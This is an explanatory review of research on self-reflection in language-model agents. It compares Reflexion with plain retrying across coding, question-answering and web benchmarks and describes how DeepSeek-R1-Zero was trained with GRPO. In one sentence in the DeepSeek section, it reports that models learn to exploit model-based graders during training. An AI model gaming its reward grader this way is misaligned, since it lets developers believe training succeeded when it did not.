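All the HotPotQA gains depend on oracle feedback. The scaffold checked each answer against the answer key and told the agent when it was wrong. Someone with a real question has no answer key. When a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong also reveals the right one. One question was whether the musician Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been a member of more bands. In the first trial, the model counted six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, and answered Doherty. After learning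 that this was wrong, it counted seven for each but still concluded that Craig had been in more, which was scored as a success.

In another published example, the agent had to name a role played by an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* in the comedy *'Allo 'Allo!*. The reflection advised searching for the actor Gorden Kaye, which the agent had already done in the failed trial. In the next trial, the agent succeeded by searching for a different actor, Sam Kelly. Examples like this show that a success after a reflection needn't be due to what the reflection recommends, though they don't show that reflections are generally useless.

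Checking answers against the key also produced errors, because the key accepted only one wording. Ozer and colleagues describe a question about a brewery in Escondido, California, to which the agent answered "Stone Brewing Co". The key had "Stone Brewing", so the scaffold marked the answer wrong. The agent then kept looking for another brewery, and in the fifth trial it ran out of actions without answering. Shinn, Labash and Gopinath had tried a looser comparison based on meaning, but it accepted some wrong answers, rejected some right ones, and needed a person to check it.

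The best-known result is for programming, where Shinn and colleagues raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. These are their scores on all five sets of problems:

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 7.5 | 15.0 |

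In the baseline, GPT-4 wrote a single program for each problem, whereas the Reflexion agent could revise its program before submitting it. Ozer and colleagues got a similar rise on HumanEval, from 81.7% to 89.4%, with just one retry. The LeetCode set has only 40 problems, so the score doubled when the agent solved six instead of three.

These results are now out of date. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports HumanEval scores of 92.1% for GPT-4o and 94.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a single program per problem. Both scores are higher than GPT-4's with Reflexion, and both models are already old.

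### How faulty tests lowered the MBPP score

MBPP is a collection of short, crowdsourced programming problems. GPT-4 alone scored about the same on MBPP's Python problems as on HumanEval's, but adding Reflexion lowered its score on the MBPP problems by three points. The most likely cause is the tests the model wrote for itself.

An evaluator of this kind can make two errors. It can pass a wrong program, in which case the agent stops and submits it. It can also fail a correct program, and then the agent tries to repair something that already works. Shinn and colleagues checked the self-written tests against the benchmark's hidden ones and found these error rates for Python:

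| Error | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that were wrong, among those that passed the self-written tests | 1% | 16% |
| Share of programs that were right, among those that failed them | 40% | 59% |

So when an MBPP program failed the model's own tests, the tests were more often at fault than the program.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the score. Take 100 problems from each set, and suppose that the error rates apply to GPT-4's first programs, about 80 of which are right. If p is the share of MBPP programs that pass the self-written tests, then

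0.84p + 0.59(1 − p) = 0.80,

which gives p = 0.84. The same calculation for HumanEval gives p = 0.68. The 100 programs then divide up as follows:

| First program | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the self-written tests and is right | 67 | 71 |
| Passes but is wrong | 1 | 13 |
| Fails but is right | 13 | 9 |
| Fails and is wrong | 19 | 7 |

On HumanEval, the agent revises 32 programs, of which 19 need revision. On MBPP, it revises 16, of which only seven need revision, and submits 13 wrong programs without revising them. Revision can therefore raise its MBPP score by at most seven points and lower it by as many as nine. The score actually falls by three points, which would happen if, for example, the agent repaired two wrong programs and broke five correct ones.

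Shinn and colleagues mainly blame wrong programs that pass the tests. When a correct program fails, they argue, the agent may still notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. But a wrong program that passes would also have been wrong without Reflexion, so such errors can only limit the gain. A score below the baseline means that the agent broke correct programs, unless the difference is just chance variation between two runs.

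Later models also wrote incorrect tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues had four models write ten tests for each problem. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right, but only 59% of its sets of tests were entirely correct. The models then revised their programs in response to the test results, without storing a reflection. Two rounds of revision with the benchmark's own tests raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval score from 94.5% to 97.6%, but the score fell to 87.2% with tests the model had written.

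Claude's score fell less, to 93.3%, when the feedback showed only that its program had failed and not the output the test had expected. Details of a failure help if the test is right, but they steer the model toward a wrong output if the test is wrong. A failed test is more likely to mean a faulty program on harder problems, such as the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. There, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% with pass/fail results alone, but the other three models still gained nothing overall.

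Chen, Tao and colleagues got more consistent results by dropping the expected outputs and instead showing the model the values of the program's variables as the program ran. The model then had to judge whether those values made sense. GPT-4o's score on a stricter version of MBPP rose from 76.5% to 79.1% after two rounds, and most of the other changes were small gains.

They also object that, in the original experiment, Reflexion checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them. This would inflate the scores, since the agent would never revise a program that was already correct. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the MBPP result, where Reflexion scored below its baseline. That could hardly have happened, except by chance, if the agent never revised correct programs.

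### What the written reflection adds

A Reflexion agent gets more attempts and more information than the baseline, so its gains might have little to do with writing about its mistakes. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out. They used GPT-4 and the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

| Self-written tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
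|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent can't tell whether its program works, so it also reflects on correct programs and sometimes breaks them. With tests but no reflection, it retries after failed tests, but it solved no more problems than GPT-4 did in one attempt. Only the full method, which uses both, did better, solving 34 of the 50 problems compared with the baseline's 30. That is a difference of eight percentage points, and the standard error of each score is about seven, so the pattern is plausible but far from certain.

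A second experiment tested whether the agent needs a reflection or only a record of what it did. Shinn and colleagues' released code can give the actor nothing from its last attempt, the full trajectory, the reflection, or both. On HotPotQA with the passages supplied, agents given the last trajectory and a reflection scored eight points higher than agents given only the trajectory. This is a better comparison than one against an agent with no memory, because both agents could see the failed attempt. However, the difference was only eight questions out of 100, and the agents were again told whether their answers matched the answer key.

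In one example from this experiment, the reflection does identify the mistake. The question asks in what field a Nepalese politician holds a master's degree. The supplied text gives the field as engineering but also describes Master of Science degrees in general, and the model answered "Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine". In its reflection, the model wrote that it had given a category of degrees when the question asked for a specific field. It then answered "Engineering". Rereading the question was enough to correct the answer because the prompt already contained the information the model needed.

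### Where it didn't help

Reflexion clearly failed on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Over four trials on 100 shopping requests, Reflexion raised the success rate from 33% to 35%, while plain retrying raised it from 33% to 34%. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment there and noted that the agent wasn't writing helpful reflections. In the early draft, they blamed the shop's search engine, because whether the agent bought the right product depended more on the quality of the search results than on its plan. If so, reflecting on the plan could do little to improve the results.

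Reflexion also did not improve starchat-beta, a small open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without the method, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models, although one weak model is limited evidence for a general rule. In early results with chain-of-thought prompting, small models similarly wrote fluent steps that didn't help them.

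Stronger models also wrote many reflections that didn't improve their answers. In the logs of their replication, Ozer and colleagues found that reflections often restated the original faulty reasoning or defended it with similar reasoning. On HumanEval, the agent sometimes repeated the same indexing mistake across attempts. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task and found that, after reflecting, they repeated the original type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts.

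A reflection can also lead the agent away from the task. One HumanEval function, named "double_the_difference", should return the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements, apparently guessing from the name. It then followed the stored reflection and rewrote the whole program, even though the correct description was still available.

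Ozer and colleagues attribute such failures to having one model act, judge and reflect. In their alternative, several critics with different instructions debate the failure, and a judge combines their views into one reflection. With GPT-3.5 in every role, this raised the HumanEval score from Reflexion's 76.4% to 82.6%, and the HotPotQA score from 44% to 47%. The HumanEval gain may be partly due to an extra attempt, since the new method allowed three trials and their replication of Reflexion allowed two. The new method also used 300 to 400 model calls per task, about three times as many as Reflexion.

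### What the scaffold decides, and how long the memory lasts

Reflexion prescribes nearly everything about how an agent reflects. The model can't decline to write a reflection, even if it has nothing useful to add, and once the memory is full, it can't keep an old reflection that it still needs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this design. An evaluator scores each action, the model is asked for a reflection when the score is zero, and the memory holds at most three reflections.

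The model writes the reflection, but the prompt constrains its content. The ALFWorld prompt includes instructions not to summarise the surroundings and to write "a concise, new plan of action" that mentions specific actions the model should have taken. The two worked examples also provide a style and sometimes, as in the desk lamp case, a ready-made diagnosis. A ReAct actor can write its own thoughts during a trial, but those go into the trajectory, and only the reflection prompted by the scaffold goes into the memory.

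A Reflexion agent can apply what it remembers only to later decisions in the same task, because it starts each new task with an empty memory. According to the ALFWorld prompt, the model will need its plan later, when it is "solving the same task". Common descriptions make the memory sound more general. The Prompting Guide, a tutorial website, recommends Reflexion for agents that need to learn from past mistakes and apply that knowledge to "future decisions". Zhao and colleagues also distinguish learning within a task from learning across tasks, and built ExpeL to carry lessons from one task to another.

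Reflexion's scaffold discards the lessons an agent learned in one room before it starts the next. This matters little for a note about where the lamp is, because the next room may have a different layout, but other lessons would be useful more widely. In one of the sample reflections, an agent that kept examining the same stove burner resolves to try a different action if it gets stuck in a loop again. A Reflexion agent that worked this out for itself would lose the lesson before the next room.

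## Tests of reflection against plain retrying

Some or all of a Reflexion agent's gain may come simply from its extra attempts. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, the tries are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k tries is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 51% after two tries and about 76% after four. So to show that reflection helps more than plain retrying, an agent that starts at 30% and gets four tries has to beat 76% rather than its starting rate.

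The formula holds for a single task but may not hold for the average success rate on a benchmark. Suppose a model averages 30% because it solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and never solves the other half. After four tries, it will have solved an expected 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%, of the tasks. If it instead always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying adds nothing. The value of a retry therefore depends on how many of the failures are due to chance.

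### Cheap baselines on HumanEval

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared published coding agents with three baselines that don't reflect:

- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests in the problem description. The temperature stays at zero, where the output still varies a little.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 and then 0.5.
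- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves up through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

They ran each method five times on HumanEval, using a GPT-4 version from April 2024. The cost is for all 164 problems.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Range over five runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | 87.8–90.9 | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | 86.0–90.9 | $3.90 |
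| Retry | 92.0 | 91.4–92.7 | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 92.1–93.9 | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 84.1–85.4 | $0.27 |

Reflexion cost about 60% more than warming and scored five points lower. The gap was wider with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where Reflexion scored 80.2% and warming scored 90.6%. The most expensive agent, which searches a tree of possible programs, cost $134.50 and scored 88.0%.

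The comparison disadvantaged Reflexion in two ways. Kapoor and colleagues kept its released settings, which allow at most two iterations, while the retry baselines had up to five attempts. The baselines also used human-written example tests, whereas Reflexion used less reliable tests written by the model. A simple baseline therefore beat the method as released, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written reflection. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that whether reflection is useful for code generation remains an open question, and that it may help on harder problems than HumanEval's.

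### Why retrying can also add nothing

Shinn and colleagues had reported the opposite for HotPotQA. Their baseline agents retried the questions they had failed and solved none of them.

Both results can hold because the failures differ. A wrong program often contains a small mistake that the next sample avoids. An agent that fails a question about several Wikipedia articles may have searched for the wrong person, and it is likely to do so again. In the formula, p is then close to zero for the questions the agent got wrong on the first attempt.

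Still, plain retries did solve some of these questions in a later test. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 HotPotQA questions with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. Retrying without memory raised the score from 36% to 50% over five trials, recovering 14 of the 64 failures. If every failed question had the same chance of being solved, that would be about 6% per retry. At that rate, an agent that retried 60 failed questions once would have only a 2% chance of solving none. The 2023 agents were probably more prone to repeat the same mistakes.

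In the same test, an agent that saw its reflections before every retry finished at 49%. It had been one or two points ahead after the second, third and fourth trials.

### Retrying on an equal budget

Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, compared direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting, Reflexion and tree of thoughts, which explores and scores several lines of reasoning. They gave each method the same amount of money instead of the same number of attempts. Each method tried every problem once, then retried the ones it failed until the budget ran out.

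Chain-of-thought prompting with plain retries was generally the most cost-efficient method. It did especially well on the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 94 of 100 puzzles, and all 100 with half the budget at a temperature of 1.0. The puzzle is nearly ideal for retrying because a program can check each answer immediately and a high temperature produces varied attempts.

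On HumanEval and HotPotQA, the simple methods levelled off earlier, as they would if each remaining problem had almost no chance of being solved on any one try. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion and tree of thoughts to overtake the simple methods on HumanEval with a larger budget, so the ranking depends partly on the budget. They also acknowledge that retrying on HotPotQA relies on the hidden answer.

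### How a failed attempt affects the next one

A reflecting agent usually sees some of its failed attempt, and seeing it can itself do harm. Verma (2026) tested this with a placebo control in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems from a version of MBPP with more tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

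| What the retry prompt contains | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The problem only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Also the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Also an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

With test feedback, the smallest model scored 12 points higher than with a single attempt, but six points lower than when it retried from the problem alone. Verma also detected no added benefit from showing the test output rather than only saying that the program was wrong.

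The likely cause is anchoring. When the failed program was in the prompt, between 33% and 68% of the retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the copying by about a third, but on the largest model it used 2.5 times as many output tokens as plain retrying for a gain of less than one point, which could easily be chance.

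The harm from seeing the failed program shrank as the models improved. Verma found the same trend in a second model family and suggests that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. Current frontier models are far stronger than any of these, so anchoring may do them little harm, but that wouldn't mean they benefit from the feedback.

### Reflection without a checker

Plain retrying needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Without one, a model can still review its own work. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, without further training.

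In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review with three prompts that asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. They allowed up to two rounds. In the oracle condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other condition, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

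| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, with oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises with the oracle and falls without it. The oracle prevents the most damaging error, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

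Even the gains made with an oracle may not come from reflection. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random from the remaining options each time the oracle rejected an answer, two further guesses would have corrected half its errors and raised its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, well above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing, apparently because it tends to stick to its first answer.

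Without a checker, the right baseline is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. With nine responses for each method, self-consistency scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports that some of Self-Refine's gain came from a weak first prompt. On a task where the model must write a text using a given list of concepts, the original prompts scored 53.0% before revision and 61.1% after. With the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. A reflection prompt can therefore appear to improve a model's work when it mainly supplies instructions that were missing from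 the first prompt.

Later work has limited the scope of these results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites them as evidence that self-correction can reduce performance on the tasks and models Huang and colleagues examined, a much narrower claim than their title. In *Illusions of reflection*, all the models tested scored higher after reflection, even though most retries repeated the original type of failure. But the study compared these scores with those from the first attempt, not from a second attempt without reflection. Developers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

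### Counting tokens in tool-using agents

A more recent experiment found a large gain from revision without an answer key. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared five versions of a ReAct agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the model's built-in thinking switched off. The study used the same method to count every token the agents read or wrote, but did not hold them to the same token budget. In the FEVER test, the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average tokens per task in brackets.

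| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3 (9,162) | 62.2 (3,508) | 75.7 (3,720) |
| One run, then one revision | 39.2 (12,399) | 63.7 (5,996) | 85.9 (4,752) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4 (27,846) | 63.3 (10,752) | 79.2 (11,434) |
| Three runs, which the model merges | 42.8 (35,398) | 66.7 (15,037) | 87.7 (13,945) |
| Reflexion, up to seven trials | 46.0 (46,567) | 78.4 (18,715) | 84.7 (5,676) |

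For the revision, the model reads the finished run and can rewrite the answer, but it can't search again. This added ten points on GSM8K and used 28% more tokens, but it added almost nothing on the other two tests. The model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading the run, but not information from a Wikipedia article it never retrieved.

The GSM8K gain seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who saw scores fall on the same test. One possible explanation is that Simhadri's agent had more room to improve. With thinking off and at most 512 output tokens per call, its first answers were right only 75.7% of the time, and the revision may have been its first chance to work through the whole problem in one go. GPT-4 started at 95.5%, so it had far fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to get wrong on revision.

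Reflexion had the highest scores on HotPotQA and FEVER, but it was the only method that used the answer key to decide when to stop. Simhadri therefore considers its accuracy higher, and its token use lower, than they would be in a realistic setting. No method retried with the answer key but without reflection, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of retrying with the key.

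The answer key is especially useful on FEVER, where each claim has only three possible answers. An agent that never repeated a rejected answer would get every claim right by the third trial. Reflexion had seven trials and still failed on more than a fifth of the claims. Simhadri examined the most expensive failures in one of the runs and found that the agent kept giving the same answer in 87% of them.

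On HotPotQA, the vote over three runs came within two points of Reflexion, using 40% fewer tokens and no answer key. Compared with a single run, Reflexion used about 486,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, while the revision on GSM8K used about 10,000. Reflexion used most of its tokens on questions it never solved. On the tenth of HotPotQA questions that took the most tokens, it averaged almost seven trials and got 8% right.

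### A courier that can't start again

Retrying from the beginning isn't always possible. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied agents in simulated environments, mainly DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a food courier in a city. It chooses orders, rides a scooter, keeps the battery charged and earns money for deliveries. Mistakes, such as delivering an order late, have lasting consequences.

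The test compared ReAct agents that used no reflection, Self-Refine or Reflexion. Self-Refine here means criticising each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The table shows the average profit per simulated hour over three runs, with the cost of running the model in brackets.

| Model | No reflection | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.39 ($12.99) | 32.74 ($22.94) | 40.54 ($12.16) |
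| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.53 ($4.16) | 15.87 ($6.75) | 32.93 ($4.46) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking on | 26.97 ($3.20) | 26.44 ($6.55) | 33.58 ($3.71) |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking off | 9.49 ($2.17) | 20.21 ($9.54) | 27.88 ($2.30) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 12.64 ($0.24) | 18.36 ($0.32) | 14.69 ($0.21) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 10.30 ($0.51) | −0.09 ($1.51) | 14.68 ($0.45) |

Self-Refine raised the cost in every row, more than quadrupling it for the large Qwen model with thinking off. It raised profit in only three of the six rows and halved Gemini's profit. Reflexion raised profit in every row at about the same cost as no reflection. But if its lessons came from earlier episodes, it had extra attempts that the agent without reflection didn't have.

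Chen, Shen and colleagues describe reflection as "a general-purpose correction layer", based on selected combinations with GPT-5 mini. Their fuller results suggest it is less general. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, Reflexion raised losses from 9.91 to 20.06 per hour. They ran each configuration only three times, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

Reflexion helped both Qwen models more when their built-in thinking was off. For the larger model, the gain was 18 with thinking off and 7 with it on. Some of what a reflection prompt adds may therefore be reasoning that a model with thinking on would do anyway.

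Step-by-step criticism can help an agent by sending it to get information that a plain retry wouldn't provide. In one case, a courier agent had collected two orders but couldn't put the food into its insulated bag because the simulator kept rejecting its command. The first critique approved a reformatted command, which also failed. The next recommended looking inside the bag before trying again. The agent did so, packed one item with a simple command, then packed the rest and continued with the delivery. Another attempt at the same long command would probably have failed too.

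### Equal attempts with recent models

The most direct test of reflection against retrying is also from 2026. Besides their HotPotQA experiment, Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with memory-free retrying on 640 cases from MiniWoB, a set of short web-page tasks, and 100 requests in the simulated shop WebShop. Both methods shared the first trial and had up to six trials in total, with the same limit on actions. The last column shows the researchers' own method, VEX². Scores are the percentages solved within six trials.

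| Tasks | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

Reflexion did better than retrying with two of the models and worse with the third. Its clearest gain was 16 points in the shop with GPT-5.4 nano, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 25. In 2023, Reflexion had barely beaten retrying in the same shop, so that earlier failure wasn't entirely due to the task. These comparisons control for the number of trials but not for the number of tokens used.

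VEX² gives the model more control over how it responds to failure. After each failed trial, the model lists several approaches, divides the remaining trials among them and writes guidance for the next trial. In one case, the agent bought a foundation in the requested shade, MN4, but the purchase didn't count as a success. With five trials left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options for the first, and none to repeating the purchase. The next trial succeeded. The scaffold still decides when the model reflects, but the model can abandon an approach instead of repairing it.

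VEX² beat plain retrying in all six settings, though with GLM-4.7-FlashX the gains were small enough to be due to chance. VEX² was Bai and colleagues' own method, and it too used extra tokens.

They also repeated the ALFWorld experiment with GPT-4o-mini and six trials. Retrying without memory solved 74.6% of the tasks, about the same as in 2023, but Reflexion solved only 76.1%, far below its original 97%. The two methods differed more in which tasks they solved than in their overall scores. Reflexion solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed and missed 13 that plain retrying solved.

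Reflections did make the agent vary its behaviour. It repeated the exact sequence of failed actions in about 38% of retries without them and 11% with them. None of the exact repeats succeeded. Verma found the opposite effect in small coding models, perhaps because those models saw the whole failed program, which is easy to copy, while a Reflexion agent sees only a short account of what went wrong.

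### When a reflection is worth more than another try

The price of a reflection is the number of plain attempts the same money would buy. Suppose a retry with reflection succeeds with probability q and costs as much as c plain retries. It is the better choice if

q > 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ.

If a plain retry succeeds 30% of the time and reflecting doubles the compute per attempt, a retry after reflection has to succeed more than 51% of the time to beat two plain retries. If a plain retry succeeds only 6% of the time, as on the failed HotPotQA questions, 12% is enough. Reflection is therefore most promising on tasks where the agent keeps failing in the same way, and least promising where its failures are mostly slips.

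Even when p is low, reflection helps only if it changes the outcome. This is more likely when the agent can find out something new, as the courier did by looking in its bag, or when the mistake is visible in the record, as with arithmetic. The model must also be strong enough to use what it finds. A reliable checker matters as much for reflecting as for retrying, because it keeps the agent from revising correct work.

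The value of reflection also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In ALFWorld, Reflexion reached its final score by the third trial and solved no more tasks in the next three. Reflection is worth more when only one or two retries are left, or when starting again takes a lot of time or compute. With many quick retries, an agent that always follows its reflections risks using every retry on one wrong diagnosis. The highest ALFWorld score, 81.3%, came from hiding the reflections from the agent at random in a quarter of the retries, but this method's final lead over both Reflexion and plain retrying could have been due to chance.

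## Reasoning models that learn to check their own work

The Qwen couriers gained less from a reflection prompt when their built-in thinking was on. In a reasoning model, this thinking often includes rechecking and correcting earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how a model can learn to do this during training without being told to. Newer models outperform it, but DeepSeek described the training method in enough detail to follow step by step.

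### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text. Developers often train such a model on worked solutions before they use reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they skipped this stage because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Each training step then went like this:

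1. The training program took 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths and coding, and put each into a fixed template. The template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, at a temperature of 1 so that they varied.
3. A rule scored the answers. In maths, it compared the final result with the true one, and in coding it ran tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the tags properly.
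4. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) adjusted the model's parameters to make the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

GRPO judges an answer only against the other answers to the same question. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the model writes four answers. Leaving out the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

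| What the model writes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a slip, re-checks and corrects it | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Makes a slip | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Makes a slip, re-checks and misses it | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses | 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training makes the re-check in the first row more likely and the one in the third row less likely. Re-checking becomes more common only if it tends to produce right answers. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the group.

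The advantage then enters the quantity that GRPO maximises. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the current parameters, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Averaged over the group, the quantity is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much a good answer can change the model in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

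DeepSeek didn't use another model to grade the reasoning, because Guo and colleagues had found that models learn to exploit such graders during training. The template therefore required only that the model reason before answering, and left whether and how to re-check anything up to the model.

### Longer answers, higher scores and the word "wait"

Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for high school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The answers also got longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to both the base model and R1-Zero. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero.

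Guo and colleagues show part of a solution the model wrote midway through training, when it was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation and later writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation, step by step. Guo and colleagues describe this as an "aha moment" and link it to a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait".

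The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports how often the model used ten reflective words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "verify" and "mistake" but also "but" and "however". By the end of training, the model used them five to seven times as often. If this means uses per answer, the words may not make up a larger share of the text, since Liu and colleagues' figures show correct answers becoming eight times as long.

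The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The longer limit may therefore have contributed to the spike, along with what the model had learned by then.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the model's successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking, then applied similar reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The checkpoint after these two stages, Dev2, allows a rough comparison between reasoning that started from human examples and reasoning that didn't:

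| Test | R1-Zero | R1 Dev2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Chinese maths olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding (%) | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| Codeforces, coding (rating) | 1,444 | 1,687 |

R1-Zero, the freer model, did better in maths and science, while the human-styled Dev2 did better in coding. But the two models also differed in other ways. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens late in training, while Dev2 was limited to 32,768, and DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The results are too mixed to settle whether human examples limit a model's performance.

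### Where the re-checking came from

R1-Zero may have inherited self-reflection from its base model. When Liu and colleagues ran the base model with DeepSeek's template, some of its responses already contained self-reflection. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which reflection was present before training began, and another in which the model learned to correct itself without using phrases like "wait".

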